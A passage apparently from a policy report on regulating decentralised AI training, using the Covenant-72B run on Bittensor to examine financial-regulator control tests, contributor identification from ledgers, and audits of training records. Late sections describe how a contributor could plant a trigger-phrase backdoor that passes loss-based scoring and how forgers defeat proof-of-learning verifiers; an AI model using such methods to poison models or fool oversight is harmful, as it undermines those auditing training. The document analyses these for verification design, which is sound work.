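Under the relevant British law, a "person" can be an unincorporated association, so the FCA could in principle pursue a group like the Ooki DAO. Anyone who carries on a regulated activity without permission risks up to two years in prison and an unlimited fine, and can't enforce agreements made as part of that activity.

In June the FCA confirmed that its rules for crypto firms would apply to DeFi that had "an identifiable controlling entity", and promised separate guidance on how it would assess decentralisation. It published the final version of the April guidance on 16 September. According to the FCA's *PS26/18* (2026), most of the 78 respondents supported its approach.

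The industry mostly objected to the test's vagueness rather than its purpose. CryptoUK (2026), a trade body, welcomed the statement that blockchain technology does not by itself put an activity outside the rules, but asked for examples of how the FCA would assess control. Aave Labs, which develops a lending protocol, strongly agreed that what people do matters more than labels such as "protocol". It wanted more certainty for developers so that the rules would not drive DeFi work out of the UK.

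The British Blockchain Association (2026) proposed that the FCA use a narrower test based on who has discretionary control over the settings that determine consumers' risk. It argued that a simple list of indicators would misclassify systems near the boundary. It also wanted the FCA to state that receiving validator rewards from a protocol, or contributing to open-source software, is not a "commercial benefit". This would do a lot to protect small participants, since nearly everyone in a crypto network gets some tokens from it.

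In November, after the final guidance was out, the trade body CryptoUK was still seeking safeguards for developers and clearer exclusions for technical services in its reply to a further FCA consultation (Basis Desk, *CryptoUK Responds to FCA CP26/36 Guidance*, 2026).

The FCA has also started to approach the problem through firms it already supervises. On 21 October it proposed guidance on how they should manage the risks of using DeFi. The guidance would create no new licence for DeFi, but a firm that can't adequately manage a protocol's risks should consider whether to use it at all (crypto research regulation lab, 2026, *When DeFi fails, who remains accountable?*). The lab expects this to push regulated firms towards protocols whose management they can explain to a supervisor. Developers outside the FCA's reach could then have a commercial reason to say who is in charge.

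None of this requires a licence for training an AI model. The FCA will regulate financial activities, such as running a crypto trading platform, holding other people's tokens or arranging staking. A British company that arranges staking on Bittensor might need permission, but a British contributor who only trains a model would not seem to need it. An AI regulator could still borrow the control test to decide whom to approach about AI training.

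### Who could change Covenant-72B

Under the test, the party most likely to be responsible for Covenant-72B is Covenant AI, which designed and adjusted the training run. The company also had a commercial interest, because by default Bittensor gives 18% of a subnet's new tokens to the subnet's owner and divides the rest equally between contributors and validators.

| Participant | What they could change | What they gained |
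|---|---|---|
| Covenant AI | Software, data, training settings and reward rules | The owner's share of new tokens, and a model under its name |
| Leading validator | Which updates entered the model | Tokens for validating |
| Ordinary contributor | Her own updates | Tokens for accepted work |
| Cloudflare | Access to the storage buckets | Ordinary customer fees |

The leading validator is the next most plausible candidate for responsibility, since it selected the updates that every contributor applied. If it only ran the scoring software it was given, it had less discretion than Covenant AI. A validator that rewrote the software to favour certain contributors would be exercising much more control.

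Cloudflare's ability to disrupt the run by closing the buckets is a poor reason to call it an operator, because it had no say over the training and earned the same fees as it would from any other customer. Similarly, under FATF's guidance, companies that only supply supporting infrastructure, such as cloud storage, do not normally count as regulated crypto businesses.

This kind of control makes regulation practical. If an authority ordered Covenant AI to stop a run, test the model or report how much computing had gone into it, the company could do most of this. It could also have required contributors to identify themselves by telling validators to reject updates from any wallet that had not gone through an identity check. Contributors were anonymous because the company chose an admission rule that allowed it.

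### Covenant AI's complaint against Jacob Steeves

Covenant AI controlled its run, but somebody else might have had power over Bittensor, the network its subnet belonged to. On 10 April 2026 the company announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit* reports that the company's statement accused Steeves, Bittensor's co-founder, of suspending token payments to its three subnets, removing its right to moderate community channels and carrying out a "unilateral deprecation of our subnet infrastructure". The statement also accused him of putting economic pressure on the company through "large, visible token sales timed to moments of operational conflict".

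Steeves denied that he could suspend the payments. Own Your Mind reports that he first responded publicly by saying that upcoming "headless" subnets would let teams operate independently of any concentrated authority. He did not rebut the other allegations in detail at that point. The promise is a little awkward for him because it suggests that teams on the existing subnets were not fully independent.

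Both men may be partly right about the payments. Bittensor divides new tokens among its subnets according to investors' demand for each subnet's own token, so a large holder who sells heavily can reduce a subnet's income without any special power to cut it off. If this is what happened, Steeves could truthfully deny suspending anything, even though his sales reduced Covenant AI's income. A regulator would have to decide whether that amounts to "sufficient influence". FATF's wording is broad enough to cover it, but ordinary investors can also sell tokens, so the size of the holding and the reason for the sale would matter.

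Covenant AI had economic power of its own. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Conviction Test* (2026), its founder, Sam Dare, sold about 37,000 TAO, Bittensor's main token, for roughly $10.2 million as he left, causing TAO's price to fall by about 25%. Own Your Mind, writing within hours of the announcement, puts the fall at 15%.

Six days after the exit, Steeves proposed a new rule for deciding who owns a subnet. People who want control would lock up the subnet's tokens for months or years in return for a "conviction" score that declines over time. Anyone whose score passed the current owner's would take over. BlockEden.xyz reports that the rule was to apply first to the three subnets Covenant AI had run.

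Under this rule a subnet would always have an owner, and the ledger would show the owner's wallet. That would help a regulator establish that somebody was in control, but the owner could be pseudonymous. An organiser could also lose control of a run halfway through to a richer challenger who had not designed it and might know little about it.

The dispute does not prove that Steeves controlled Bittensor. Covenant AI had an obvious interest in blaming him, and neither side seems to have published records that would settle the matter. But if its allegations are true, a regulator could have approached both Steeves and Covenant AI about Covenant-72B, since Covenant AI still had power over the training run even if Steeves had power over the network.

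### The 2024 emergency stop

An earlier incident is better evidence of central control over Bittensor because the people who exercised that control described it themselves. On 2 July 2024, thieves began emptying users' wallets with keys they had obtained through a tampered copy of Bittensor's software, which somebody had put on a public download site in May. They took about $8 million in tokens, some of which investigators later traced. According to a timeline published the next day by the Opentensor Foundation, which then maintained the network, its staff noticed the transfers after 20 minutes. Fifteen minutes later, they put the computers that validated the blockchain behind a firewall and switched the network into "safe mode".

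The network stopped processing transactions, but its computers continued to produce blocks, so press reports were slightly inaccurate in calling this a halt of the chain. The effect on users was much the same as a halt, because nobody, including any thief, could move tokens.

The foundation could act so quickly because it ran the validating computers itself. These are different from the subnet validators who score contributors. According to Bittensor's documentation at the time, three foundation employees, known as the Triumvirate, proposed changes to the network, and a group of leading validators then approved them. These arrangements may have changed since, and the foundation's use of this power in a 2024 emergency does not prove that Steeves personally could cut off a subnet in 2026.

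A similar stop during the Covenant-72B run would have blocked new registrations and score submissions, but it would not have turned off anyone's chips. Contributors already had the model, the training text and the locations of one another's storage buckets, so they could have kept training for a while if they were willing to work without new rewards. An authority that wanted to end the run would have done better to approach Covenant AI as well.

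If staff can freeze a network within 35 minutes of a theft, they can't easily maintain that it runs without them, which weakens the claim that there is nobody to regulate. They may still have good reasons to refuse a government's request, or be outside its jurisdiction, but those objections are separate from whether they are able to act.

Organisers could respond by actually giving up control, as the developers of Tornado Cash did with their main contracts. But then nobody could correct problems during a training run. Covenant AI had to intervene when progress stalled, and might otherwise have wasted months of computing. The Ooki case also suggests that transferring control to "the community" does little to avoid liability if the community can still vote to change the software.

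### Why contributors are a harder case

An ordinary contributor has almost none of the powers that count as control under the control test. She can't change the rules or decide what data others use. She can only refuse to take part, and if she leaves, another contributor takes her place. All 20 contributors could have stopped Covenant-72B by leaving together, but they would have needed a way to organise. Even then, the group's power to stop a run does not make each member responsible for it.

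She does receive a commercial benefit, which is one of the considerations in the FCA's draft. A regulator that gave this a lot of weight could reach nearly everyone in the network, which is why the British Blockchain Association wanted the FCA to rule out protocol rewards as evidence. But contributors do more for a run than passive investors do, and a regulator might reasonably distinguish someone who rents out a single server from a firm that supplies a large part of the computing.

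Criminal liability would usually require knowledge as well. Storm's conviction rests on the claim that he knew criminals were using Tornado Cash. A contributor to a general-purpose language model has no comparable reason to expect a crime and can't know what strangers will do with the model years later. She would have such a reason if the organiser had openly announced that the model was for writing malware.

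Prosecutors may still try to hold many more people liable. Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports that a prosecutor at the hearing implied that people whose money Tornado Cash had mixed with criminal funds might also be liable. This was a remark made in argument, not a charge or a ruling. A similar theory for AI would make every contributor liable for the whole model, although most could not supply basic facts about it, such as how much computing power was used to train it.

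The distinction between contributors and organisers no longer holds if one person uses many wallets. Nobody outside the network knows how many people held Covenant-72B's UIDs. If a single firm had filled 12 of the 20 places in each round, it could have threatened to stop the run, which would have given it real influence over the organiser. It might also have held a large stake as a validator under another address. Each wallet would look like a minor participant, and a regulator would have to find out which wallets shared an owner before it could apply the control test correctly.

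## How far ledger records can identify contributors

Anyone can see which Bittensor UIDs share a coldkey, but learning who holds the coldkey is much harder because the ledger contains no verified legal names. An investigator usually has to trace the wallet's records to a company, such as a currency exchange or a storage provider, and ask who its customer is. Most of Covenant-72B's contributors would probably be easier to find than a thief, since they had little reason to hide. But investigators have a way to compel answers when they are investigating a crime, and contributors usually have not committed one.

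### What the ledger holds

Bittensor describes the state of each subnet in a table called the metagraph, which anyone can download. The table has a row for every registered contributor and validator. Most of the fields below come from Bittensor's *The Subnet Metagraph*. Contributors publish their storage details separately.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| UID | A numbered place on the subnet | Who held the place before or after |
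| Hotkey and coldkey | The keys that sign for the work and control the money | Who has the keys |
| Registration block | When the current holder joined | Whether the same person had joined before |
| Scores and payments | How validators rated the work and what it earned | What hardware did the work |
| Storage location and read key | Where the contributor's updates were | Who paid for the storage |
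| Network address and port | A possible link to a hosting company | Whether the address is accurate |
| Identity | A name the holder chose to publish | Whether the name is real |

Many participants have no reason to fill in the identity field. A sample printout in Bittensor's documentation lists a subnet's owner as "Owner14" and shows a blank identity field for the next participant.

The network address could be more useful, because an internet provider or hosting company can often match one to a customer. On many subnets, contributors have to publish an address so that validators can send requests to their machines. But according to Bittensor's *Mining*, the command for this only writes the address to the ledger and does not start a server at that address, so the entry is the contributor's own statement. Covenant-72B's contributors may not have published an address at all, since they exchanged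 updates through cloud storage.

Contributors did have to publish read keys for their storage buckets. Bittensor's *commitments* documents a query that lists the data each hotkey has published and the block in which it appeared. An investigator would probably find the read keys through this query. If the bucket still existed, she could open it with a working key, without the contributor's help.

Most computers that follow the blockchain keep only recent data. For data more than 300 blocks (about an hour) old, Bittensor's *Subtensor Node Basics* recommends an archive node, a computer that stores everything since the first block. An archive node can reproduce the metagraph at a past block, so an investigator could list which keys held each UID throughout the Covenant-72B run. This history will last as long as somebody keeps running archive nodes. Somebody seems likely to, because the public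 websites that display Bittensor's records depend on them.

The records most likely to contain a name are off the ledger. Cloudflare has the storage accounts, hosting companies have rental contracts, and exchanges have customer files. Bittensor does not control how long these companies keep their records. The contributors' updates are also off the ledger, in storage buckets that the contributors own and can presumably empty.

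### Seventy UIDs and an unknown number of people

Lidin and colleagues call their count of 70 UIDs a lower bound on the number of distinct participants. That would be right if changes of owner were the only source of error. But other errors make the count too high, so there could also have been fewer than 70 people.

UIDs can change owner quickly. A subnet has 256 places by default, and when all are taken, each new registration evicts the participant who earns least. By default, newcomers are safe from eviction for only about 13.7 hours. A single UID could therefore have several unrelated holders within a week. A contributor who lost her place and registered again could also receive a different UID, in which case Lidin and colleagues would have counted her twice.

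One person can also hold many UIDs at once. A hotkey can have only one UID per subnet, but a coldkey can control many hotkeys. *Subnet Metagraph Data*, a guide from the Bittensor data service Taostats, gives an example in which one coldkey holds 12 UIDs on the same subnet. That would be nearly 5% of a subnet with 256 places.

Bittensor makes repeated registration more expensive. By default, each registration raises the price of the next by 26%, so ten in quick succession raise it about tenfold, but the price then halves every 72 minutes. The default minimum and maximum prices are 0.0005 and 100 TAO, or about 14 cents and $27,600 at the price of roughly $276 per TAO implied by Sam Dare's sale in April 2026. Most of that range would not be much of an obstacle to someone who already pays $50 an hour for each server.

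But extra UIDs are of little use without extra hardware. Lidin and colleagues explain in the Templar paper that the validator's check on assigned text is also meant to catch a contributor who registers several times and uploads the same update under each UID. A UID that contributed steadily is therefore fairly good evidence of a working server, but much weaker evidence of a separate person.

An investigator could improve on the published count by using an archive node to count coldkeys. This would combine UIDs that openly share an owner, but it would still count someone who used two coldkeys twice. It would also count a firm with 30 employees as one participant, which might be what a regulator wants.

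Coldkeys can also change hands. Bittensor's *Rotate or Swap your Coldkey* explains how to move everything a coldkey controls to a new one after a wait of about five days. The guide is mainly for people whose key has leaked, but it also covers transfers to a new owner. The ledger links the old key to the new one in both cases, so an investigator cannot tell from the link whether the wallet has been sold. If she identifies the current holder, she still has to establish that the same person held the key during the training run.

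### Linking addresses that look unrelated

Researchers have developed ways to group addresses whose connection is less obvious. In *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues grouped addresses that funded the same Bitcoin payment. The payer needs the private keys for all of them, so they probably have the same owner. They used a second rule to identify the new address to which a payer's software sends the change.

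The researchers then made 344 transactions with exchanges, shops, gambling sites and other services, and recorded the addresses these businesses used. This gave them 1,070 labelled addresses. By applying each label to the rest of an address's group, they linked about 1.8 million addresses to named services.

The researchers had no list of true owners to check this against, so they estimated the error rate indirectly. A change address normally receives money only once, so one that receives money again was probably mislabelled. By this measure, the first version of the second rule was wrong 13% of the time. They reduced this to 0.17%, partly by waiting a week before labelling an address. Even then, a few mistakes merged Mt. Gox (then the largest exchange), the illegal market Silk Road and several other services into a single group of 1.6 million addresses, and the researchers had to tighten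 the rule again.

Meiklejohn and colleagues identified businesses rather than individual users. They concluded that an agency with the power to demand records would be well placed to identify the users, because so much money passed through a few large services.

An ordinary payment on Bittensor or Ethereum comes from one account, so the Bitcoin method of linking addresses that fund the same payment does not apply. *Address Clustering Heuristics for Ethereum* (Friedhelm Victor, 2020) relies mainly on the way exchanges receive money. An exchange often gives each customer a personal deposit address, so two wallets that pay into the same one probably belong to the same customer. With this and two other rules, Victor grouped 17.9% of Ethereum's active user addresses and inferred that more than 340,000 owners had several addresses each. The 17.9% measures coverage and does not show how often the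 groups were correct.

The deposit rule should also work on Bittensor, where exchanges accept TAO at deposit addresses. Bittensor's ledger also records which hotkeys belong to each coldkey, so an investigator does not have to infer those links. No published study appears to have measured how many coldkeys could be grouped using the deposit rule.

Companies such as Chainalysis sell similar analysis, with names attached to the groups, to police forces and exchanges. Outsiders find it hard to test because they rarely know who actually owns the addresses. In the American prosecution of Roman Sterlingov over Bitcoin Fog, a mixer, a Chainalysis executive testified that she knew of no scientific evidence on the accuracy of the company's software. Judge Randolph Moss still admitted the analysis in February 2024, and a jury convicted Sterlingov the next month. The jury also heard other evidence, so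 the conviction provides little evidence about the software's error rate.

Errors also accumulate along a trail. If an investigator is 95% sure of each of three independent links between a training wallet and an exchange account, she should be only about 86% sure of the whole chain. That may justify asking the exchange a question, but it would be a poor basis for fining someone.

### Tracing the 2024 theft

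The theft that led Bittensor's managers to freeze the network in July 2024 is a good test of how far tracing can go. Reports of its size differ because The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) covers only the final attack, on 2 July, while later reports of $28 million or more add two earlier thefts and use higher token prices.

Thirteen theft victims assigned their claims to a company, which sued two former Bittensor developers and a rejected job applicant in January 2025. The court's first order in *JustM2J LLC v. Brewer* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) summarises the tracing described in the complaint. The thieves took just over 1,000 TAO on 30 May, 28,368 on 1 June and 32,395 on 2 July. About 60% of the tokens taken on 2 July ended up at two deposit addresses, one at each of the exchanges KuCoin and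 MEXC.

The complaint lists destinations for about $22.1 million of the $28.5 million allegedly stolen in the three thefts. That $22.1 million includes $1.7 million last seen entering Railgun, a service that hides transaction details. The judge remarked that the company had not explained why the destinations added up to less than the losses. Even so, the investigators traced much of the money to specific accounts at specific businesses, although the thieves had tried to conceal it.

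They had more trouble connecting it to the defendants. A later order from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, in August 2025, sets out the allegations. Some concern the ledger, including a claim that one defendant's wallet had sent money to a suspected laundering address. Others do not, such as the claim that one of the developers was among only six people with the key needed to upload the tampered software. The defence replied that even after a forensic investigation, nobody had traced any stolen funds to a named defendant. The judge did not decide who was right, because the only question was whether evidence-gathering should wait.

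In October 2025 the pseudonymous investigator ZachXBT published a further link. According to Protos' *ZachXBT cracks Railgun privacy to expose Bittensor hacker*, he matched deposits into Railgun with withdrawals by their timing and amounts, and described the result as "high confidence". He traced some of the money to an address that one defendant's wallet had funded. The defendant had acknowledged owning the wallets but denied any part in the theft.

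Protos goes too far in concluding that this work seems to undermine Railgun's privacy completely. Manning (2025) reports in *How Criminals Used Anime NFTs To Launder $28 Million Bittensor Hack* that ZachXBT himself called the proof circumstantial. The digital art purchases that provided this link accounted for only about $100,000, less than half a percent of the total. A person can also receive stolen money without knowing where it came from, so owning a wallet on the trail does not prove that someone is a thief.

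The US District Court for the Eastern District of California partly granted the defendants' motions to dismiss on 17 November 2025. The federal wiretap claims survived, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alleged $30 Million Bittensor Thieves Must Face Wiretap Claims* (2025). No court appears to have decided since then who stole the tokens.

A contributor to a training run would be easier to identify in one important respect, because the ledger already connects the contributor's wallet to the run. Bittensor pays contributors directly for work that validators have scored. Investigators would therefore only have to establish who owned the wallet, whereas in the theft case they also had to establish whether the money in it was stolen.

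### The companies that know the names

A regulator who wants to know who held a certain UID in November 2025 can get the hotkey and coldkey from an archive node, then check which other UIDs the coldkey held. Bittensor charges the registration fee to the coldkey, so the contributor needed some TAO before earning any. The contributor may have bought it on an exchange, and may later have sold the earnings on one. If the regulator can recognise the exchange's address in the coldkey's history, she knows which company to ask.

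American and European exchanges generally have to verify their customers' identities and keep the records for five years after an account closes. The ledger will outlast many of these records, so an investigator who traces a transaction to the right exchange in 2035 may find that the exchange has deleted the customer's name.

For Covenant-72B, the regulator could ask Cloudflare who owned the contributor's storage bucket instead of tracing payments. Each contributor uploaded about 2 gigabytes a round, or around 140 gigabytes a day. Unless she deleted old updates quickly, she probably needed a paid account, and a payment card would lead the regulator to a bank that had checked her identity. If she rented her server, the hosting company would have similar records.

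These companies can name the account holder, who may not be the person who ran the server. The account could belong to an employer, a reseller, or a friend who lent his card. The identification is much more reliable if two companies independently supply the same name.

Companies normally disclose a customer's records only when the law requires it, and getting those records can be slow even after a large theft. In February 2025 the court refused to freeze the accounts that had received the stolen Bittensor tokens, but it allowed some early requests for evidence. The plaintiff later subpoenaed Coinbase, an American exchange, for records of eight addresses that it believed were indirectly connected to the defendants. Coinbase stopped preparing the records when the defendants asked the court to pause the process. The judge largely rejected that request in August 2025, more than 13 months after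 the final theft.

The victims could go to court over a loss, but contributing to an openly published language model is not a crime, and a regulator who only wants to know who took part may have no legal basis for a subpoena. The European Commission can demand information from a model's provider under the AI Act, but that power does not clearly extend to the companies that stored the contributors' updates.

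A deliberate attack on a training run would be different, because a prosecutor would have a possible crime to cite when asking Cloudflare for the attacker's name. Bittensor's *τemplar*, which describes the earlier Templar run, recounts how somebody disrupted the whole subnet one Christmas Day by submitting updates with very large values. The developers spent 48 hours fixing the problem. They could protect the run by changing the software, without learning who was responsible, but a prosecutor would have needed the attacker's name.

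### When the company is abroad

Coinbase was an obvious company for the plaintiff to approach, but only one of the listed deposit addresses belonged to it, accounting for $300,000 of the $22.1 million. Much of the rest went to Binance, WhiteBIT, HTX, KuCoin and MEXC, which are all based outside the United States.

An American court may be unable to enforce a subpoena against a foreign exchange that has no office or assets in the United States. Prosecutors can instead ask the exchange's home government for help under a mutual legal assistance treaty, but this often takes months. Some exchanges cooperate voluntarily to keep their licences and access to banking. Others are in countries that rarely answer treaty requests, and some never asked the customer for a name.

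Storage companies are easier to reach across borders. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American prosecutors can require an American company to hand over data it controls even if the servers are abroad. Cloudflare therefore could not refuse merely because a contributor's storage bucket was in Frankfurt. The European Union's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, lets judicial authorities in one member state send an order directly to a communications or storage provider's representative in another, normally with a ten-day deadline.

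Both laws are for criminal investigations, so they would help a prosecutor pursue someone who had sabotaged a run, but not an AI regulator who wanted to know whether 12 of the 20 contributors were the same firm. The regulator might do better to ask the organiser, Covenant AI, although it had no need to collect names and may not know.

Tracing also has limits that no legal power can remove. A trail can end at a mixer, and if a contributor has never sold her tokens, there may be no exchange with a record of who she is. The storage route depends on a design choice that the next organiser need not repeat. A government with a criminal case and friendly relations with the right countries could probably name many of Covenant-72B's contributors, but probably not all.

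### The privacy cost of a permanent record

The early steps of an investigation require no legal authority because a coldkey's balance, earnings and periods of activity are public. A contributor who published her home network address can stop advertising it with a single command, but archive nodes will still have the earlier entry.

Most of this information is harmless until someone links it to a name, which can happen through a data breach or a court order. In May 2025 Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed customer support staff to copy data on 69,461 customers, including names, home addresses, images of identity documents and some transaction histories. A criminal who matched such data to a coldkey could learn where a wealthy contributor lived. Rules requiring more companies to verify their customers would help investigators but would also create more files like this.

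Mistakes can also harm the people wrongly identified. A court lets the accused reply before it decides, but an amateur investigator can publish an accusation at once. If an error like the one that merged Mt. Gox with Silk Road led someone to the wrong contributor, that contributor might have to prove that a wallet was not theirs, which is difficult because nobody can prove that they don't have its key.

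European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances. An exchange can erase its records once its legal duty to keep them has expired, but the operators of a public blockchain cannot easily erase entries from a ledger designed to be permanent. Even if a contributor who joined one training run in 2025 closed her accounts and never used Bittensor again, a stranger could still connect all her ledger entries to her decades later.

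## How far records can prove what was trained

Covenant-72B's records are good evidence that the contributors' updates improved the model. They don't prove how much computing anyone did, or that nobody trained on other text. An auditor could learn much more by repeating a small random sample of the work, which would cost about $5,000 in server rent. However, Covenant AI does not seem to have collected the files needed for this.

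### How a validator scores an update

Gauntlet, the scoring system behind both Templar and Covenant-72B, relies on the model's loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts a piece of text. Lidin and colleagues define a contributor's score on a text sample *D* as:

LossScore = L(θ, *D*) − L(θ − βΔ, *D*)

θ is the shared model, Δ is the contributor's pseudo-gradient, and β sets how much of it the validator applies for the test. The score is the loss before the update minus the loss after it, so a positive score means the update helped.

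The validator measures how much an update lowers the loss, once on text assigned to the contributor and once on random text. If the loss falls from 2.510 to 2.503 on the assigned text and from 2.500 to 2.496 on the random text, the scores are 0.007 and 0.004. An update usually helps most with the text that produced it, so the higher score on the assigned text suggests that the contributor trained on it.

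A single comparison could easily come out this way by chance, so the validator keeps a running average, μ:

μ_new = γ × μ_old + (1 − γ) × *s*

The value of *s* is +1 if the assigned text gets the higher score and −1 if it gets the lower one. If γ is 0.9 and the old average is 0.50, passing raises the average to 0.55 and failing lowers it to 0.35. Someone who ignores her assigned text should pass about half the time, so her average drifts towards zero. The validator also multiplies μ by 0.75 whenever she fails a basic check, for example by uploading late.

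Loss scores vary a lot from round to round, even for the same contributor. The validator therefore uses the random-text scores only to rank contributors against each other, using OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. The validator multiplies each contributor's rating by μ, subtracts the lowest result in the group, squares the difference and converts the squares into shares of the total. Three contributors with results of 3, 2 and 1 would get 80%, 20% and 0%. The validator posts these shares to the ledger, but not the losses behind them.

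### What a good score shows

A contributor who ignored her assigned text would have about one chance in 1,000 of passing ten comparisons in a row. A long run of passes is therefore strong evidence that her updates drew on that text. The evidence is somewhat weaker for Covenant-72B. Lidin and colleagues say its assignments could overlap, so a contributor who copied an update from someone with much the same text might still pass.

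A contributor with a good score may also have trained on other text. Gauntlet's designers wanted contributors to process more than the minimum, and in their simulation a contributor who trained on 800,000 tokens a round clearly outranked one who trained on the standard 400,000. A high score is therefore a rough sign of more computing, but nobody can convert scores into tokens or FLOP because better settings can also raise them.

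A malicious contributor could also plant a backdoor by adding a few training examples that teach the model to behave differently when its input contains a secret phrase. If her update still improved predictions on ordinary text, it would pass the validator's loss test.

The validator receives only a file, so it can't tell which chips produced the update or what country they were in. The shares on the ledger are even less informative because they depend on how well other contributors did. The same work could earn 20% against weak contributions and 5% against strong ones.

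Publishing more statistics would not solve the problem. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested several statistical detectors on training records, and none could tell genuine records from fabricated ones that reused real statistics. The researchers caught the fabrications by repeating parts of the training. Their models had at most 500,000 parameters, but copying a large model's statistics should be no harder.

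### The files an auditor would need

To repeat a contributor's work, an auditor needs the model she started from, her text in the order she used it, her code and settings, and the seeds for any random choices. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, a system for checking outsourced fine-tuning, point out that the state of the optimiser must be saved along with the model's parameters, because training depends on both. The optimiser is the program that decides how to change each parameter.

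Covenant-72B's contributors used an optimiser called AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every parameter. They also carried over values that compression had left out of earlier updates. Two contributors who began a round with the same model and the same text could therefore produce different updates. At 32 bits per value, the averages and carried-over values take up about 870 gigabytes for each contributor.

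The ledger can't hold files of that size, but it can hold their hashes. If a contributor posted a hash every round, an auditor could later ask for the files, recompute the hashes and confirm that the contributor had not altered the files. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) separates this check from whether the training was correct. A contributor can hash an invented file as easily as a genuine one, so the auditor still has to repeat some of the training calculation.

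### Replaying a sample

The auditor must wait until the contributor has posted her hashes before choosing which work to repeat. Otherwise the contributor could do honest work only where she expected a check. SciCheck suggests using the hash of the next block on the blockchain as a source of random numbers that nobody knows in advance. The auditor then loads the saved state, repeats the 30 training steps, compresses the result and compares it with what the contributor uploaded.

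If *k* out of *N* records are false and the auditor checks *s* of them at random, the probability of catching at least one is:

P = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*)

In an example from Xia and colleagues, an auditor who checks 10 of 200 steps has a 41% chance of catching a cheat who falsified ten steps, but a 5% chance if the cheat falsified only one.

Covenant-72B's final checkpoint is number 6,190, which implies slightly more rounds than the estimate from the token total. At 16.9 accepted updates per round, the run had about 104,600 accepted updates. If 1% were false, an auditor who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Each check would take 20 minutes on a server with eight B200s, so the audit would take 100 hours and cost about $5,000 at mid-2026 rental prices. Training all the accepted updates would have cost about $1.7 million at the same prices.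 But if an attacker had planted a backdoor in a single update, the audit would have a 99.7% chance of missing it.

Storage is a bigger obstacle than computing. Saving every contributor's state in every round would take about 91 petabytes, or 91 million gigabytes. Contributors could save only every tenth round, but the auditor would then have to replay five or six rounds on average to check one, raising the bill to about $27,000. SciCheck has the verifier draw its sample during training, so the trainer can delete everything else. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

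Xia and colleagues tried to save work by checking suspicious steps more often, using the losses and update sizes the trainer reported. Compared with a purely random audit, this took 49% or 67% less time when the trainer had cheated by changing the learning rate, but 38% longer when the trainer had skipped updates, because the skipped steps looked ordinary. In other tests, they repeated 2,100 steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and got exactly the same results. Those tests were much lighter than Covenant-72B's training because they used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the main model fixed.

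Macrocosmos designed replay into IOTA. Quinque and colleagues describe validators who pick a contributor at random, repeat part of the work and compare the results, without telling the contributor when they are watching. But replay requires contributors to follow the prescribed method exactly. Gauntlet lets contributors rewrite their software to train faster, so an auditor replaying Covenant-72B's training would need each contributor's version of the code.

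### Forged training records

Two computers can correctly run the same training step and still get slightly different results, because they add numbers in different orders and round along the way. Most replay methods therefore accept small differences, and a forger can exploit that tolerance.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) was an early attempt to let developers prove that they had trained a model rather than stolen it. The developer saves checkpoints and a record of the data used between them. A verifier repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and accepts any result within a set distance of the next saved checkpoint. The method was meant to make forging a record take at least as much computation as training the model.

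Zhang and colleagues found a way to forge these records. A forger starts with the finished model and invents a series of checkpoints leading up to it, each very close to the one before. If the verifier tolerates a difference of 0.10 and neighbouring checkpoints are only 0.05 apart, training that barely changes the model will still produce a result close enough to the next checkpoint to pass.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack worked only when the verifier's settings were lenient. But the team, which included the method's inventors, devised attacks that needed less computation and worked under a range of settings. The original verifier saved time by checking only the largest changes in each pass through the data, so a forger could control which stretches it checked. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody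 could build a provably secure version without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

Anyone can download Covenant-72B and try to invent a training history for it. Checkpoint hashes posted during the run would have made this much harder, because a forger would have had to commit to the early checkpoints before the finished model existed.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added two defences. The first derives the order of the training data from a hash of the whole dataset, so changing even one character reshuffles all of it and a forger can't choose a convenient order. The second relies on a model predicting text unusually well just after training on it. A verifier can check for this effect by testing each checkpoint on a sample of the text that supposedly came just before it. Gauntlet uses much the same idea during training when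 it compares assigned and random text.

Testing 1% of the data in this way took about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. The test exposed invented checkpoints and skipped data in experiments on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, and the memorisation effect was clearer in a model with a billion. The test can't detect extra text that the developer never mentioned, because the verifier doesn't know what to test. Replaying part of the training can catch such text if the verifier happens to choose a stretch where it was used. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would miss small additions, including backdoors.

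*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger attack, in which a dishonest trainer changes selected answers while leaving benchmark results almost the same. The attack defeated proof-of-learning and the training-data tests in at least one setting each, but never succeeded against the paper's own method. That method compares the changes that training makes at each step rather than the resulting parameters, and sets its tolerance by measuring how much honest results differ across types of GPU. It added 14.3% to the computation required in a test on the language model Qwen3. The checks depend on a committee with an honest majority, which is hard to guarantee if members join under wallet addresses and one person can hold several.

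### Settling disputes about a single step

Gensyn's approach is to have at least two parties do the same job and investigate only if their answers differ. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes how a referee with little computing power can settle the dispute. Each side sends hashes of, say, 20 checkpoints. The referee finds the first pair that differ, and both sides repeat that twentieth of the training with more frequent checkpoints. They repeat this process until they have narrowed the dispute to one training step, then compare hashes for each operation within it. The referee has to calculate only the first operation on which they differ, such as one matrix multiplication. With 20 checkpoints at each stage, the two sides repeat less than 6% of the training.

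This works only if honest computers produce exactly the same results. Gensyn wrote a software library, RepOps, that makes different GPUs add numbers in the same order. Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with RepOps took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on a T4, a smaller chip. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model took 126% longer. The 2025 version ran on one GPU at a time, whereas each Covenant-72B contributor needed at least eight.

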